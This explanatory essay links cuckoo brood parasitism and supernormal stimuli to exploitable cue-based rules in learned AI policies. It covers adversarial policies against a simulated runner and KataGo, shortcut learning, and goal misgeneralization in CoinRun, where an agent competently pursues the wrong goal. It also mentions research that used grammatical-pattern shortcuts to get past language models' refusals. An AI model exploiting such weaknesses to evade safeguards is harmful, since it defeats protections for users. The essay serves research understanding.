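# How learned policies' reliance on simple cues makes them exploitable by other agents

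## What it means for one agent to exploit another's rule

The common cuckoo builds no nest and instead lays each egg in the nest of a smaller songbird, such as the reed warbler. The warblers incubate the egg and feed the chick. They keep bringing it insects even though it looks little like a young warbler, soon grows to several times their size, and has usually pushed their own eggs out of the nest.

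A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its young for others, its hosts, to raise. Many species of cuckoo, cowbird and honeyguide depend on this entirely, and a catfish in Lake Tanganyika does something similar to fish that carry their eggs in their mouths. Many hosts recognise foreign eggs and throw them out, which is probably why the eggs of so many parasites resemble those of their hosts. But a warbler that has accepted a cuckoo's egg will generally feed the chick, as if it followed a rule like "bring food to whatever begs in the nest". That rule works well when there are no cuckoos around, since whatever begs in the nest is almost always the warbler's own offspring, but it also leads the warbler to feed an unrelated cuckoo chick that begs.

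Software agents that learn from reward also come to act on features that usually accompany what matters. Researchers have looked in simulated robots, Go programs and agents built on language models for rules that other agents can trigger in the same way. The comparison with cuckoos may be loose, and testing it requires terms from game theory and the study of animal communication.

### Policies, cues and signals

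A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. The part of a warbler's policy that matters to a cuckoo sends the warbler out for more insects in response to the sights and sounds of the nest. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies a software counterpart, a simulated humanoid runner that has to get past a second humanoid, the blocker, and cross a finish line. At every time step, the runner's policy, a neural network, turns the position, velocity and contact forces of the runner's joints and the position of the blocker's joints into movements.

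Training shaped the runner's policy to increase its reward, a number that depended mostly on winning. The warbler's policy came largely from natural selection, where the closest equivalent to reward is the number of offspring that survive to breed. The parallel is imperfect because training adjusts one network repeatedly, while selection acts on differences among many birds across generations.

A cue is a feature of the world that an agent uses as a guide to action, whether or not anyone produced it for that purpose. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith drafted a similar definition, and Hasson (2000), in *Debating about Animal Signals & Communication*, wrote to him that it did not exclude signals. Many biologists do exclude signals. Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*, use the word only for features that did not evolve to communicate, such as the movement of grass that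 an owl uses to find a mouse. The broader sense suits the study of exploitation better, because the receiver often cannot tell whether it is responding to a signal or to a feature that did not evolve to communicate.

A signal differs from a mere cue in how it came about. Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal in 2003 as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because "the receiver's response has also evolved" (quoted in Stegmann 2013, *Introduction*). The idea can also apply to learned behaviour, since a learner can keep up an act because of its effect on someone else. One sound can contain both a signal and a cue. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to warn off predators, which makes it a signal, but Stegmann notes that its click rate also rises with the snake's body temperature. Warm snakes are quicker and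 more dangerous, and California ground squirrels grow more vigilant when they hear a warm snake's rattle. The faster clicking is a cue because it did not evolve to inform them.

The positions of the blocker's joints are cues for the runner in this way. Ordinary blockers do not position their joints to inform the runner, but a runner that cannot see the joint positions does worse against these blockers, so its policy must use those positions to some extent.

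Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, distinguishes signals, cues and coercion by whether the sender's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver and whether the receiver's response evolved to be affected by that behaviour. Both conditions hold for a signal. Only the second holds for a cue in the narrow sense, and only the first holds for coercion, such as a push. Coercion matters for the robots because a blocker that knocks the runner down has coerced it, whereas one that makes the runner fall without touching it has acted through the runner's own policy.

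Exploitation often begins when one party uses as a signal a feature that another party has for unrelated reasons. *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry* describes how the eyespots on many insects look like the eyes of animals that prey on small birds. The predators' eyes evolved for other reasons and are only a cue to danger, but the insects' spots are a signal, because they evolved to make birds shy away. *The ecology and evolution of cues and signals in animal interspecies cooperation* (Dunkley, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) defines a manipulative signal as one that changes the perceiver's behaviour to the signaller's benefit and at the perceiver's cost, and the cuckoo chick's begging fits that definition.

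How easily a cue can be exploited depends partly on how much faking it harms the faker. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) models a trait, such as the length of a male bird's tail, whose best value for ordinary purposes such as flight rises with the male's quality. If that value rises steeply, a poor male can pass for a good one only by growing a tail far from his own optimum, which harms him badly. If it rises gently, faking does little harm, and good males have to exaggerate the trait to stand apart. The model concerns courtship, and its signals stay honest at equilibrium, but the same reasoning suggests looking for exploitable cues among those that an outsider can produce with little disadvantage to itself and without having the thing they usually go with. For example, a simulated blocker rewarded only for winning loses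 no reward merely by adopting a strange posture.

### Turning a game into a problem for one player

The contest between runner and blocker is a two-player zero-sum Markov game, a kind of game that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states, each of which describes everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next (for the robots, where both bodies are and how they are moving). In each state *s* the attacker picks an action *a* and the victim, the agent whose policy is under attack, picks an action *b*. The game then moves to a new state *s′* with probability

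T(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*),

and the attacker receives a reward R(*s*, *a*, *b*, *s′*). "Zero-sum" means that the victim receives exactly the negative of this, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Each player tries to maximise its total reward over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

With two players learning at once this is a hard problem, since each is a moving target for the other. Now suppose the victim stops learning. Its policy is a fixed table of probabilities, π(*b* | *s*), the chance that it takes action *b* in state *s*. The attacker can then average over what the victim will do:

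P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π(*b* | *s*) · T(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*).

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. It can be removed from the reward in the same way, which leaves a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning. For the attacker, the victim is now part of the environment's dynamics.

The attacker does not need to know π, either. Gleave and colleagues' attacker could observe only the victim's actions, not its network's weights, and it learned by trial and error over many games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues also let their attacker run the victim's network on any position. Both attackers were adversarial policies, which are trained to make one particular victim do badly using only the ordinary actions of a shared environment. Such a policy cannot tamper with the victim's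 sensors. It can change what they record only by acting in the environment, as a pedestrian changes what a self-driving car's camera records by moving in front of it.

This kind of exploitation depends on the victim's policy staying fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend that assumption on the ground that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. A frozen network changes only when someone retrains it, whereas host birds can evolve new responses to a signal over generations. Smit points out that a signalling system lasts only if it benefits both sides on average, because otherwise selection favours receivers that respond differently.

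### Best response and exploitability

Write U(α, π) for the total reward that an attacker with policy α can expect against a victim with policy π. The best response to π is the α that makes U(α, π) as large as possible. Exploitability measures how much this attacker gains beyond what it would have got against perfect play:

exploitability(π) = max_α U(α, π) − V.

V is the minimax value of the game, the lowest average payoff to which a victim's policy can limit an opponent that knows the policy and plays the best response to it. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one, V is zero.

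If a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. Always playing rock breaks even against the same player, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore a best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. An attacker who didn't know these percentages could find the weakness by trying each option and keeping score. After a hundred rounds of paper, the attacker's average winnings would typically be about three standard errors above zero.

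Constant paper is far more exploitable than the rock-heavy player it exploits, since it loses a full point every game to constant scissors. Constant scissors, in turn, loses to the rock-heavy player by an average of 0.25 points a game. This circular pattern is called non-transitivity, and it means that no single ranking from weak to strong can predict who will beat whom.

For rock-paper-scissors, the maximum can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can compute an exact best response to a Go program. Researchers instead train an attacker and measure how well it does. The result is a lower bound on the maximum, because the true best response does at least as well as any attacker they train. Researchers can therefore establish a weakness by finding a successful attack, but they can't rule one out when an attack fails, because the search may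 have been poor.

The definition also depends on the game being zero-sum, where a perfect policy cannot be exploited. When interests partly coincide, as they do among drivers on a road, even the best available policy may be exploitable, which is why Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum contests. The warbler's case is not zero-sum, since a host's loss need not equal a cuckoo's gain. The warbler's feeding rule could be the best one available to it over a lifetime of nests and still fail badly in the nest with the cuckoo.

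### Self-play, in theory and in practice

Designers of game-playing agents have long used self-play to counter exploitation, training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. These opponents can gain by exploiting any weakness the agent has, so training should remove it.

This is a theorem for idealised versions of the procedure. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each player tallies the other's past moves and plays a best response to their average. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players have played too much rock, they switch to paper, and once they have played too much paper, they switch to scissors. These swings change the averages less and less as the tallies grow, and each move's share approaches a third. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by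 changing policy alone. An equilibrium policy is unexploitable because the opponent's best response to it earns only V, which makes the formula above equal zero.

Practical self-play only approximates fictitious play, which requires an exact best response at every round, because a neural network takes a limited number of small steps towards a better response. In a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest copy can also cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever settling on a mixture of the three. Drawing opponents from a store of older versions, as the runner's developers did, reduces this cycling but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

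Training in small steps can also end in a local equilibrium, where no slight change to either policy helps, although a drastic one would. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even on victims at such an equilibrium, because the attacker starts from a random network, which is probably far from anything the victim met in training. A self-play agent also meets only the situations that it and its training opponents produce. The runner practised against blockers that were themselves learning to block, so its training left out most of what a humanoid body can do.

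Wang and colleagues observe that self-play still tends to find the easy exploits and make the victim immune to them, so the weaknesses that survive should be hard to find. Other researchers had argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players improve, which gave some reason to hope that these weaknesses would fade with skill. But Wang and colleagues found a clear exception at a level well above that of human professionals.

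### Three ways to lose

An agent may lose because its opponent is better. A club player who loses to a grandmaster has not been tricked, and the grandmaster would beat nearly everyone else at the club too. Researchers can rule this out by looking for non-transitivity. Wang and colleagues' attackers beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, yet lose to human amateurs, so general strength at Go cannot explain their wins. By the same standard, Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call a stronger Go program an attack on KataGo, even if it took fewer resources to train.

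Failure on unfamiliar input is harder to separate from exploitation, because a policy may go wrong whenever it meets something unlike its training, even if no one is steering it. To control for this, Gleave and colleagues tested two opponents that were just as odd but had not learned to do harm. One moved at random and the other lay limp. Both won less than 1% of the time in sumo and in the runner's game, but 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Unfamiliarity alone therefore explains little of the trained attackers' success in most of the games, though it may explain much of it in the shoot-out. The trained attackers still drove the victims' networks into highly unusual internal states, which suggests that their exploit works partly because it is unfamiliar. The cuckoo chick seems to do nearly the opposite, by giving its host a signal close to the ones the host already responds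 to.

To show that an agent exploits a specific rule, an experimenter has to manipulate the suspected cue. If an attack works through what the victim observes, hiding the attacker from the victim should defeat it. Gleave and colleagues tested this by giving the runner a fixed, typical position in place of the blocker's real one, and the attack stopped working. This shows that the attack depended on the runner seeing the blocker's position, but it doesn't tie the effect to any particular posture. Ornithologists can instead supply the cue without the chick, for instance by playing recorded begging calls beside a nest.

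## Why evolution and training produce rules based on simple cues

The male three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose underside turns red in the breeding season, attacks other red males that enter his territory. He also attacks many red objects that look nothing like a fish, but this seldom harms him. In *Eidoppen zijn gevaarlijk* ("Eggshells are dangerous"), the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen (1960) put the odds at about a thousand to one that a red thing entering the territory is another male rather than something like a cherry or a mail van. The simple rule "attack red" can work well for the fish as long as nothing around him benefits from faking the colour.

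### The arithmetic of a cheap cue

Suppose that an agent gains 1 whenever it acts correctly and 0 when it makes an error. It can follow a cue that is right 98% of the time and costs nothing to use, or it can make a full check that is always right but costs 0.05 in time and effort. The average payoffs are

cue rule: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

full check: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

The cue rule's payoff is 0.03 higher, even though it makes all the errors. More generally, if checking reduces the payoff by *c*, a cue with accuracy *p* does better whenever its expected loss from errors, 1 − *p*, is less than *c*.

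Now suppose that a share *q* of encounters involve a fake, which the cue rule always accepts, at a loss of 5 each time. The full check catches the fakes and still earns 0.95. The cue rule earns

(1 − *q*) × 0.98 − 5*q* = 0.98 − 5.98*q*,

which is more than 0.95 as long as

*q* < 0.03 / 5.98 ≈ 0.005.

So the cue rule remains the better policy until about one encounter in 200 is a fake. If fakes turn up once in a thousand encounters, the cue rule still earns about 0.974, and neither selection nor reward would favour replacing it. A larger loss lowers this threshold, to about one in 1,700 if the loss is 50 instead of 5.

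This calculation treats *q* as a fixed property of the environment. But an attacker that profits from each fake has a reason to raise *q*, and if it can seek out one victim, it can push that victim's *q* towards 1 and their average payoff towards −5. A low rate of fakes in the past is therefore weak evidence of how well the rule will do once an attacker is looking for agents that follow it.

In nature, a few things limit *q*. Cuckoos are limited in number and have to find nests at the right time. If they become common enough, selection also starts to favour hosts that check more carefully, until the disadvantages of further checking outweigh the benefits. A frozen software policy cannot adapt in this way.

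The example also treats all ordinary errors as equally harmful, but in reality some do more harm than others. Black-headed gulls carry empty eggshells away from the nest after a chick hatches, and Tinbergen's team had found that crows and herring gulls took more eggs when a shell lay beside them. To learn how the gulls recognise a shell, the team left small bent strips of painted metal on the rims of nests. The gulls removed 92 of 240 strips painted dark khaki, like the outside of a real shell, and 85 of 240 painted white, like the inside, but only 19 of 240 painted a light lettuce green. Tinbergen suggested that a gull that removed green things would never finish plucking leaves and would strip the nest of its cover. Removing a strip of metal does a gull very little harm. Tinbergen offered this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits the idea that selection adjusts a rule to the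 errors that are both common and harmful.

### Information that animals sense but do not use

Animals seem to rely on crude cues even when their senses can detect more specific ones. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes a wasp that hunts honeybees and will hover near almost any moving object of the right size, including a stick hanging from a thread. It leaps only if the object smells of bee, and stings only after a further cue, probably from touch. The wasp can smell bees from a long way off and uses smell to find a bee it has dropped, but smell has no effect on whether it starts to hover.

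This order makes sense because hovering near a stick wastes only a few seconds, so a loose visual cue is good enough to start the hunt. The wasp applies stricter tests before it commits further. A stickleback's attack seems to have fewer safeguards. In tests in more than 20 territories, males attacked models with red undersides much more intensely than models in neutral colours, and the model's exact shape had little or no effect. European robins are a more extreme case. A robin holding a territory will attack a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

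Most responses depend on the combined effect of several cues. A male grayling butterfly pursues passing females, and he responds most to a model female that is dark, flutters and comes close. Painting a white, gliding model dark increases his response about as much as making it flutter. Tinbergen and others called this heterogeneous summation. It resembles a points system in which the animal responds once the total is high enough, whichever cues contributed the points. An imitator might therefore lack most features of the real thing and still trigger the response if it supplies enough of the others.

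### Gull chicks and the red rod

In a points system, the real object doesn't necessarily get the highest score. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The best-known example comes from herring gulls. The parent has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip, and it regurgitates food when its chicks peck at the patch.

In experiments reported in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each altered slightly, and recorded the pecks. The object that drew the most pecks was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, rather than any of the heads.

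*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) repeated the comparison in a related species, using incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. They pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, about 27% more than the 17.1 pecks they gave a model head. In another test, ten chicks chose between two red strips of card, one plain and one with three white stripes. When the stripes were a millimetre wide, the chicks pecked the striped card an average of 13.6 times and the plain one 1.0 times.

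Exaggerating the cue increased the response only up to a point. Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks rods of seven thicknesses. The average number of pecks rose from 13.3 for a rod 1 millimetre thick to 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12 millimetres.

A well-known correction to these experiments concerns the colour of the patch rather than the rod. In the data Tinbergen published in 1948, herring gull chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though textbooks often credit him with showing that they prefer red to other colours. He later attributed this result to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others. He adjusted his figures to allow for that, but never reran the experiment with equal exposure. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions. Chicks preferred red when they saw every model equally often,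 but when they saw the red-patched model more often, they lost interest in it disproportionately and red was not the favourite. Tinbergen's adjusted conclusion was therefore about right.

The evidence on long, thin bills is also mixed across species. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* found that a long, thin bill was no better than a standard one at eliciting pecks, although Ross-Smith cites later work by Hailman as evidence that this species does show supernormal pecking.

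Biologists disagree about why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, where the red patch looks longer and thinner. But Ross-Smith's chicks pecked a model of the bill's underside no more than the ordinary head, and chicks of some gull species whose adults have no red patch also respond supernormally. Ross-Smith found some support for another explanation, that the rod resembles food. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and striped, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks call when they peck at model heads but stay fairly quiet when they peck at rods. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that the preference is just a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

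If the food explanation is right, the rod exploits a rule that selection shaped for a different purpose. In that case, studying an agent one task at a time could miss some of its weaknesses.

These rules are also less fixed than the word "instinct" implies. In *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969), Hailman argued that a gull chick's experience strongly affects how its feeding behaviour develops. Ross-Smith found that among chicks reared by their parents, the heavier and presumably older ones pecked less at flat cardboard heads and more at realistic ones. Adult gulls learn too. Tinbergen had some black-headed gulls sit on black wooden eggs for five or six weeks, and they then removed 13 of 50 black strips from their nests, whereas gulls with normal eggs removed 3 of 49. Inheritance seems to supply a rough rule, which experience then narrows to whatever the animal usually meets. (Whether cuckoo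 chicks are themselves a supernormal stimulus is disputed, and *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that their calls did not make barn swallows bring more food.)

### How a response can peak beyond the real thing

Psychologists have produced something very similar by training animals in the laboratory. They reward an animal for responding to one stimulus, such as light of a certain wavelength, but not for responding to another. They then test it on a range of wavelengths. In an effect called peak shift, the animal often responds most strongly to a wavelength it has never seen, on the far side of the rewarded one from the unrewarded one.

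An explanation that the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 shows why it might happen. Reward creates a tendency to respond, E, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades for stimuli that differ from it. Lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, I, centred in the same way on the unrewarded stimulus. The response to a stimulus *x* is the difference between the two:

R(*x*) = E(*x*) − I(*x*).

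E peaks at the rewarded stimulus, so a small step in either direction hardly changes it. But a small step farther from the unrewarded stimulus reduces I. E − I therefore keeps rising past the rewarded stimulus and peaks somewhere beyond it.

For example, if both tendencies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one unit, their centres are one unit apart, and I is half as tall as E, then the response is about 0.70 at the rewarded stimulus and about 0.74 at a point 0.3 units further from I's centre. The animal responds correctly to everything it met in training, and its preference for the new stimulus comes from how it generalizes.

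The effect can be weak, as *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports in bumblebees, which visited a new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself. The response also need not fall within the tested range. *Endless forms of sexual selection* distinguishes peak shift from "open-ended" preferences, which keep growing as the feature becomes more extreme. Biologists have traditionally used "supernormal" for inherited responses and "peak shift" for learned ones, but Ross-Smith notes that some researchers regard the two as essentially the same.

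Neural networks show such biases too. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak simulated females that each used a small network to recognise males of their own species. Selection kept the networks that did this well, but those networks also had preferences that had not been selected for, including stronger responses to some exaggerated males than to real ones. When the males could evolve too, they evolved towards these preferences. As Ross-Smith explains, a species adapts to the relatively small number of stimuli it has met, and its responses to other stimuli stay hidden until a new one appears.

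A simple model like this shows that hidden preferences can arise without serving any purpose, but not that a particular preference in a real bird arose that way. A network of a few dozen units leaves out nearly everything about a bird's brain.

David Krakauer and Rufus Johnstone (1995), in *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, used neural networks to model signallers and receivers that evolve together. Their simulations allowed both exploitation and honesty, and the cost of signalling strongly influenced which one evolved. This fits Biernaskie and colleagues' reasoning about which traits are easy to fake.

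### From fragile image features to CoinRun

Machine-learning researchers first found the same problem in image classifiers. By 2014 they knew that a change to a picture too slight for people to notice could make a network confidently misclassify it. Many saw this as a defect, a kind of noise in what the network had learned.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in their 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Images contain faint patterns that people overlook but that help predict what the picture shows. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns, even though an attacker can alter them with tiny changes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on this research, describes a test of this explanation. The researchers trained a new network entirely on altered pictures with labels that would look wrong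 to a person. For example, they changed pictures of birds so that an earlier network classified them as bicycles, then labeled them "bicycle". The new network still did well on unaltered pictures of birds and bicycles, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

In the terms of the worked example, these patterns are accurate cues that are very easy to fake. But they may not account for every such failure. The same essay describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on both spheres. A deliberate search can find these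 points, though random sampling almost never does.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) groups many such findings under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a cue that works in training but is not what the task depends on. In one example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position, so it fails when the shapes swap places. Ordinary tests miss this because test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and have the same accidental patterns. The paper also describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing the colours of its walls but were actually smelling the paint.

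When two cues both predict the answer, as position and shape can, a network may learn only the simpler one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) tested this with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, shuffling only the digits between images reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing, while shuffling only the photographs made almost no difference. The network relied on the digits alone, which are much easier to tell apart than the photographs.

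Unlike in the worked example, the photographs were at least as accurate a guide as the digits, and using them would have taken no extra computation, since the network processes the whole picture anyway. The better rule was just harder to learn. Training changes a network in small steps that reduce its errors, and learning a simple cue reduces them soonest. Once the network has learned that cue, few errors remain to drive further changes. Even if the cue is right only 98% of the time, just 20 examples in every thousand still produce errors that could move the network toward a better rule.

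*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning agents. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Each level had a new computer-generated layout, but during training the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the hazards skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

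In training, getting the coin and going right earned exactly the same reward, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which of the two its designers intended. In the new levels, it competently pursued the wrong goal, whereas a confused agent would have fallen into pits or stood still. That competence makes such an agent more useful to anyone who can control what it pursues. CoinRun has no opponent, so the experiment shows how an exploitable rule can arise, but not that anyone has exploited it.

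### What more varied training data can do

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin randomly placed in some of the levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less likely the agents were to miss the coin and run on to the end. A level with the coin in an unusual place is like an encounter in which the cue fails, because training there rewards going to the coin more than running to the end.

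Recent robot policies learn from much larger collections of data, but size alone doesn't guarantee variety. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) studies policies that learn many tasks by imitating recorded demonstrations. These demonstrations usually come from many smaller datasets that different laboratories made separately. The paper traces shortcuts to the limited variety within each dataset and the large differences between datasets.

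Suppose that one laboratory films its robot from the left and records only pouring, while another films from the right and records only stacking. The camera angle then identifies the task every time, so a policy can perform perfectly in training while ignoring its instructions. If it is later asked to stack while the camera is on the left, it may well pour. Ten times as many recordings from each laboratory would not fix this. If a tenth of each laboratory's recordings showed the other's task, the camera angle would indicate the right task only 90% of the time, and if half did, it would not predict the task at all. So a collection can look diverse overall but still let a policy rely on a simple cue if each part of it is narrow.

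Laboratories cannot always re-record all their data, but the same work found that well-chosen changes to existing recordings can also reduce shortcuts, in simulation and on real robots.

Language models learn from far more varied data than any robot, yet they take shortcuts too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Chantal Shaib and colleagues (2025) studied the link between a question's grammatical pattern and its subject. If questions about geography tend to share a pattern in training, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of the subject. It may then answer with a place name even when given nonsense with the same grammar. The researchers found signs of this in both open and commercial models, including GPT-4o. They also used such patterns to get past some models' refusals of harmful requests, so another party can exploit the shortcut. They recommend a remedy much like the one for robots,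 which is to vary the grammar within each subject, because variety across the whole collection does not break the link.

Varying the training data this way only prevents reliance on the cues that someone thought to vary. A laboratory can film every task from every angle, but if the colour of the table still perfectly predicts what the robot should do, the robot may learn to rely on it. An attacker could then mislead the robot just by covering the table with a cloth of a different colour.

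## How cuckoo chicks get hosts to feed them

After a common cuckoo chick removes its hosts' eggs from the nest, it has no competitors for food. But songbirds normally bring less food to one chick than to four, and a young cuckoo needs about as much as a whole brood of reed warblers. It depends on its hosts for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after leaving it.

Davies (1999) reports in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* that the common cuckoo's hosts accept any foreign chick they find in their nest, so a cuckoo chick does not need a trick to stay there. The hosts do adjust how much food they bring, and biologists have worked out much of the rule they follow.

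### A chick that sounds like a brood

Size alone does not seem to explain why reed warblers work so hard to feed a cuckoo chick. In experiments published in 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers fed it less than they feed a cuckoo, and about as much as they feed a single chick of their own.

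A lone reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, and a whole brood of reed warblers about 3.6 times. A lone cuckoo chick calls about 5.6 times a second. Each of its calls is much like a single warbler chick's, but at that rate they sound to a human ear like a nest full of hungry warblers.

The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush. When the loudspeaker played either cuckoo calls or the calls of a warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo.

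Noise from the loudspeaker alone might have changed the parents' behaviour, so the researchers also played recordings beside ordinary warbler broods. The parents brought more food when they heard cuckoo calls or the calls of a whole warbler brood, but not when they heard a single warbler chick. These experiments tie the extra feeding to specific calls rather than to noise in general.

### How calls make up for missing mouths

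Reed warblers also use visual cues. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) found that parents combine the area of open mouth the chicks show with the rate of calling. Together, the two cues indicate the chicks' need for food more accurately than either does alone.

A lone cuckoo does badly on the visual cue because it has only one mouth to show. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the warblers count one point for each warbler-sized mouth and one for each call per second, and bring food in proportion to the total. A brood of four scores

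4 + 3.6 = 7.6.

If the cuckoo's larger mouth counts as two, the cuckoo scores

2 + 5.6 = 7.6

and gets the same amount of food. If it called only as fast as a real brood, it would get about a quarter less. The real rule cannot be quite this simple. A blackbird would score about 3 and a lone warbler chick 1.3, yet the warblers fed the two about equally. But the example shows why a cuckoo might have to call faster than the brood it replaces.

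Davies, Kilner and Noble first described the cuckoo chick's calls as mimicking a brood. A year later, Kilner and colleagues concluded that the chick succeeds by tuning into its hosts' sensory predispositions instead. A lone cuckoo shows too little mouth and makes too many calls to be a good copy of a brood, but it has the same effect on the parents.

Comparisons between hosts support this view. The chicks of different host species have differently structured calls, and Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) found that cuckoos do not copy these differences. The rate at which cuckoos call does vary with the host species, as it should if each host has its own feeding rule. (This may be why, in the experiment that *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes, cuckoo calls made barn swallows, a rarely used host, bring less food.)

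Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, considered other reasons for the rapid calling. The cuckoos' begging varied with their hunger and seemed to work only as a request for food, not as a way to stop the hosts from rejecting the chick. The cuckoos also did not need more food than a brood of reed warblers, since they grew about as fast as four reed warbler chicks together and more slowly than a blackbird chick.

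Hosts bring a cuckoo chick only about as much food as they bring an average brood of their own, even though the chick is unrelated to them and has no obvious reason to spare them effort. Warblers can work harder for a short time if an experimenter adds chicks to their nest. Davies suggests that a cuckoo may not benefit from relying on a rate of feeding that its hosts cannot keep up. Unlike a simulated blocker, which only has to make the runner fall once, the cuckoo needs its hosts for about five weeks.

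### Red mouths and yellow wings

A cuckoo chick's mouth is much brighter and redder than a warbler chick's, but experiments suggest that the colour does not get it more food. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested the popular idea that the cuckoo succeeds because its mouth is a supernormal stimulus, like the red rod that gull chicks peck at. They reddened the mouths of the hosts' own chicks, and robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than the others in the same nest. Changing the mouth colour of whole reed warbler broods also made no difference to how much food the parents brought in total.

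Some birds do seem to favour red mouths. In an experiment with great tits, chicks with mouths dyed red got twice as much food on average as other chicks when the nest box had an extra window, though the difference was not statistically significant in ordinary, darker boxes. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* (Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues, 2011) also argues that earlier tests of mouth colour did not account for how birds see. Birds can see ultraviolet light, so a dyed mouth that looks like a cuckoo's to a person may not look like one to a warbler. The earlier tests are therefore good evidence against a general preference for redness in these hosts, but weaker evidence about how they respond to the cuckoo's actual mouth colour.

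The chick of another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, does seem to use a visual signal to get food. It too throws out its nestmates, which leaves it with only one mouth to show. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes how the chick raises and shakes its wing almost every time a parent brings food. This displays a patch of skin the same colour as the inside of its mouth, as if there were another open mouth in the nest.

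Hosts sometimes mistake the chick's yellow wing patch for a mouth. In *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo*, Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005) report seeing host parents try to place food on the patch. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that chicks got less food when Tanaka and Ueda painted the patches black. The patches don't look much like mouths to people, but the nests are fairly dark.

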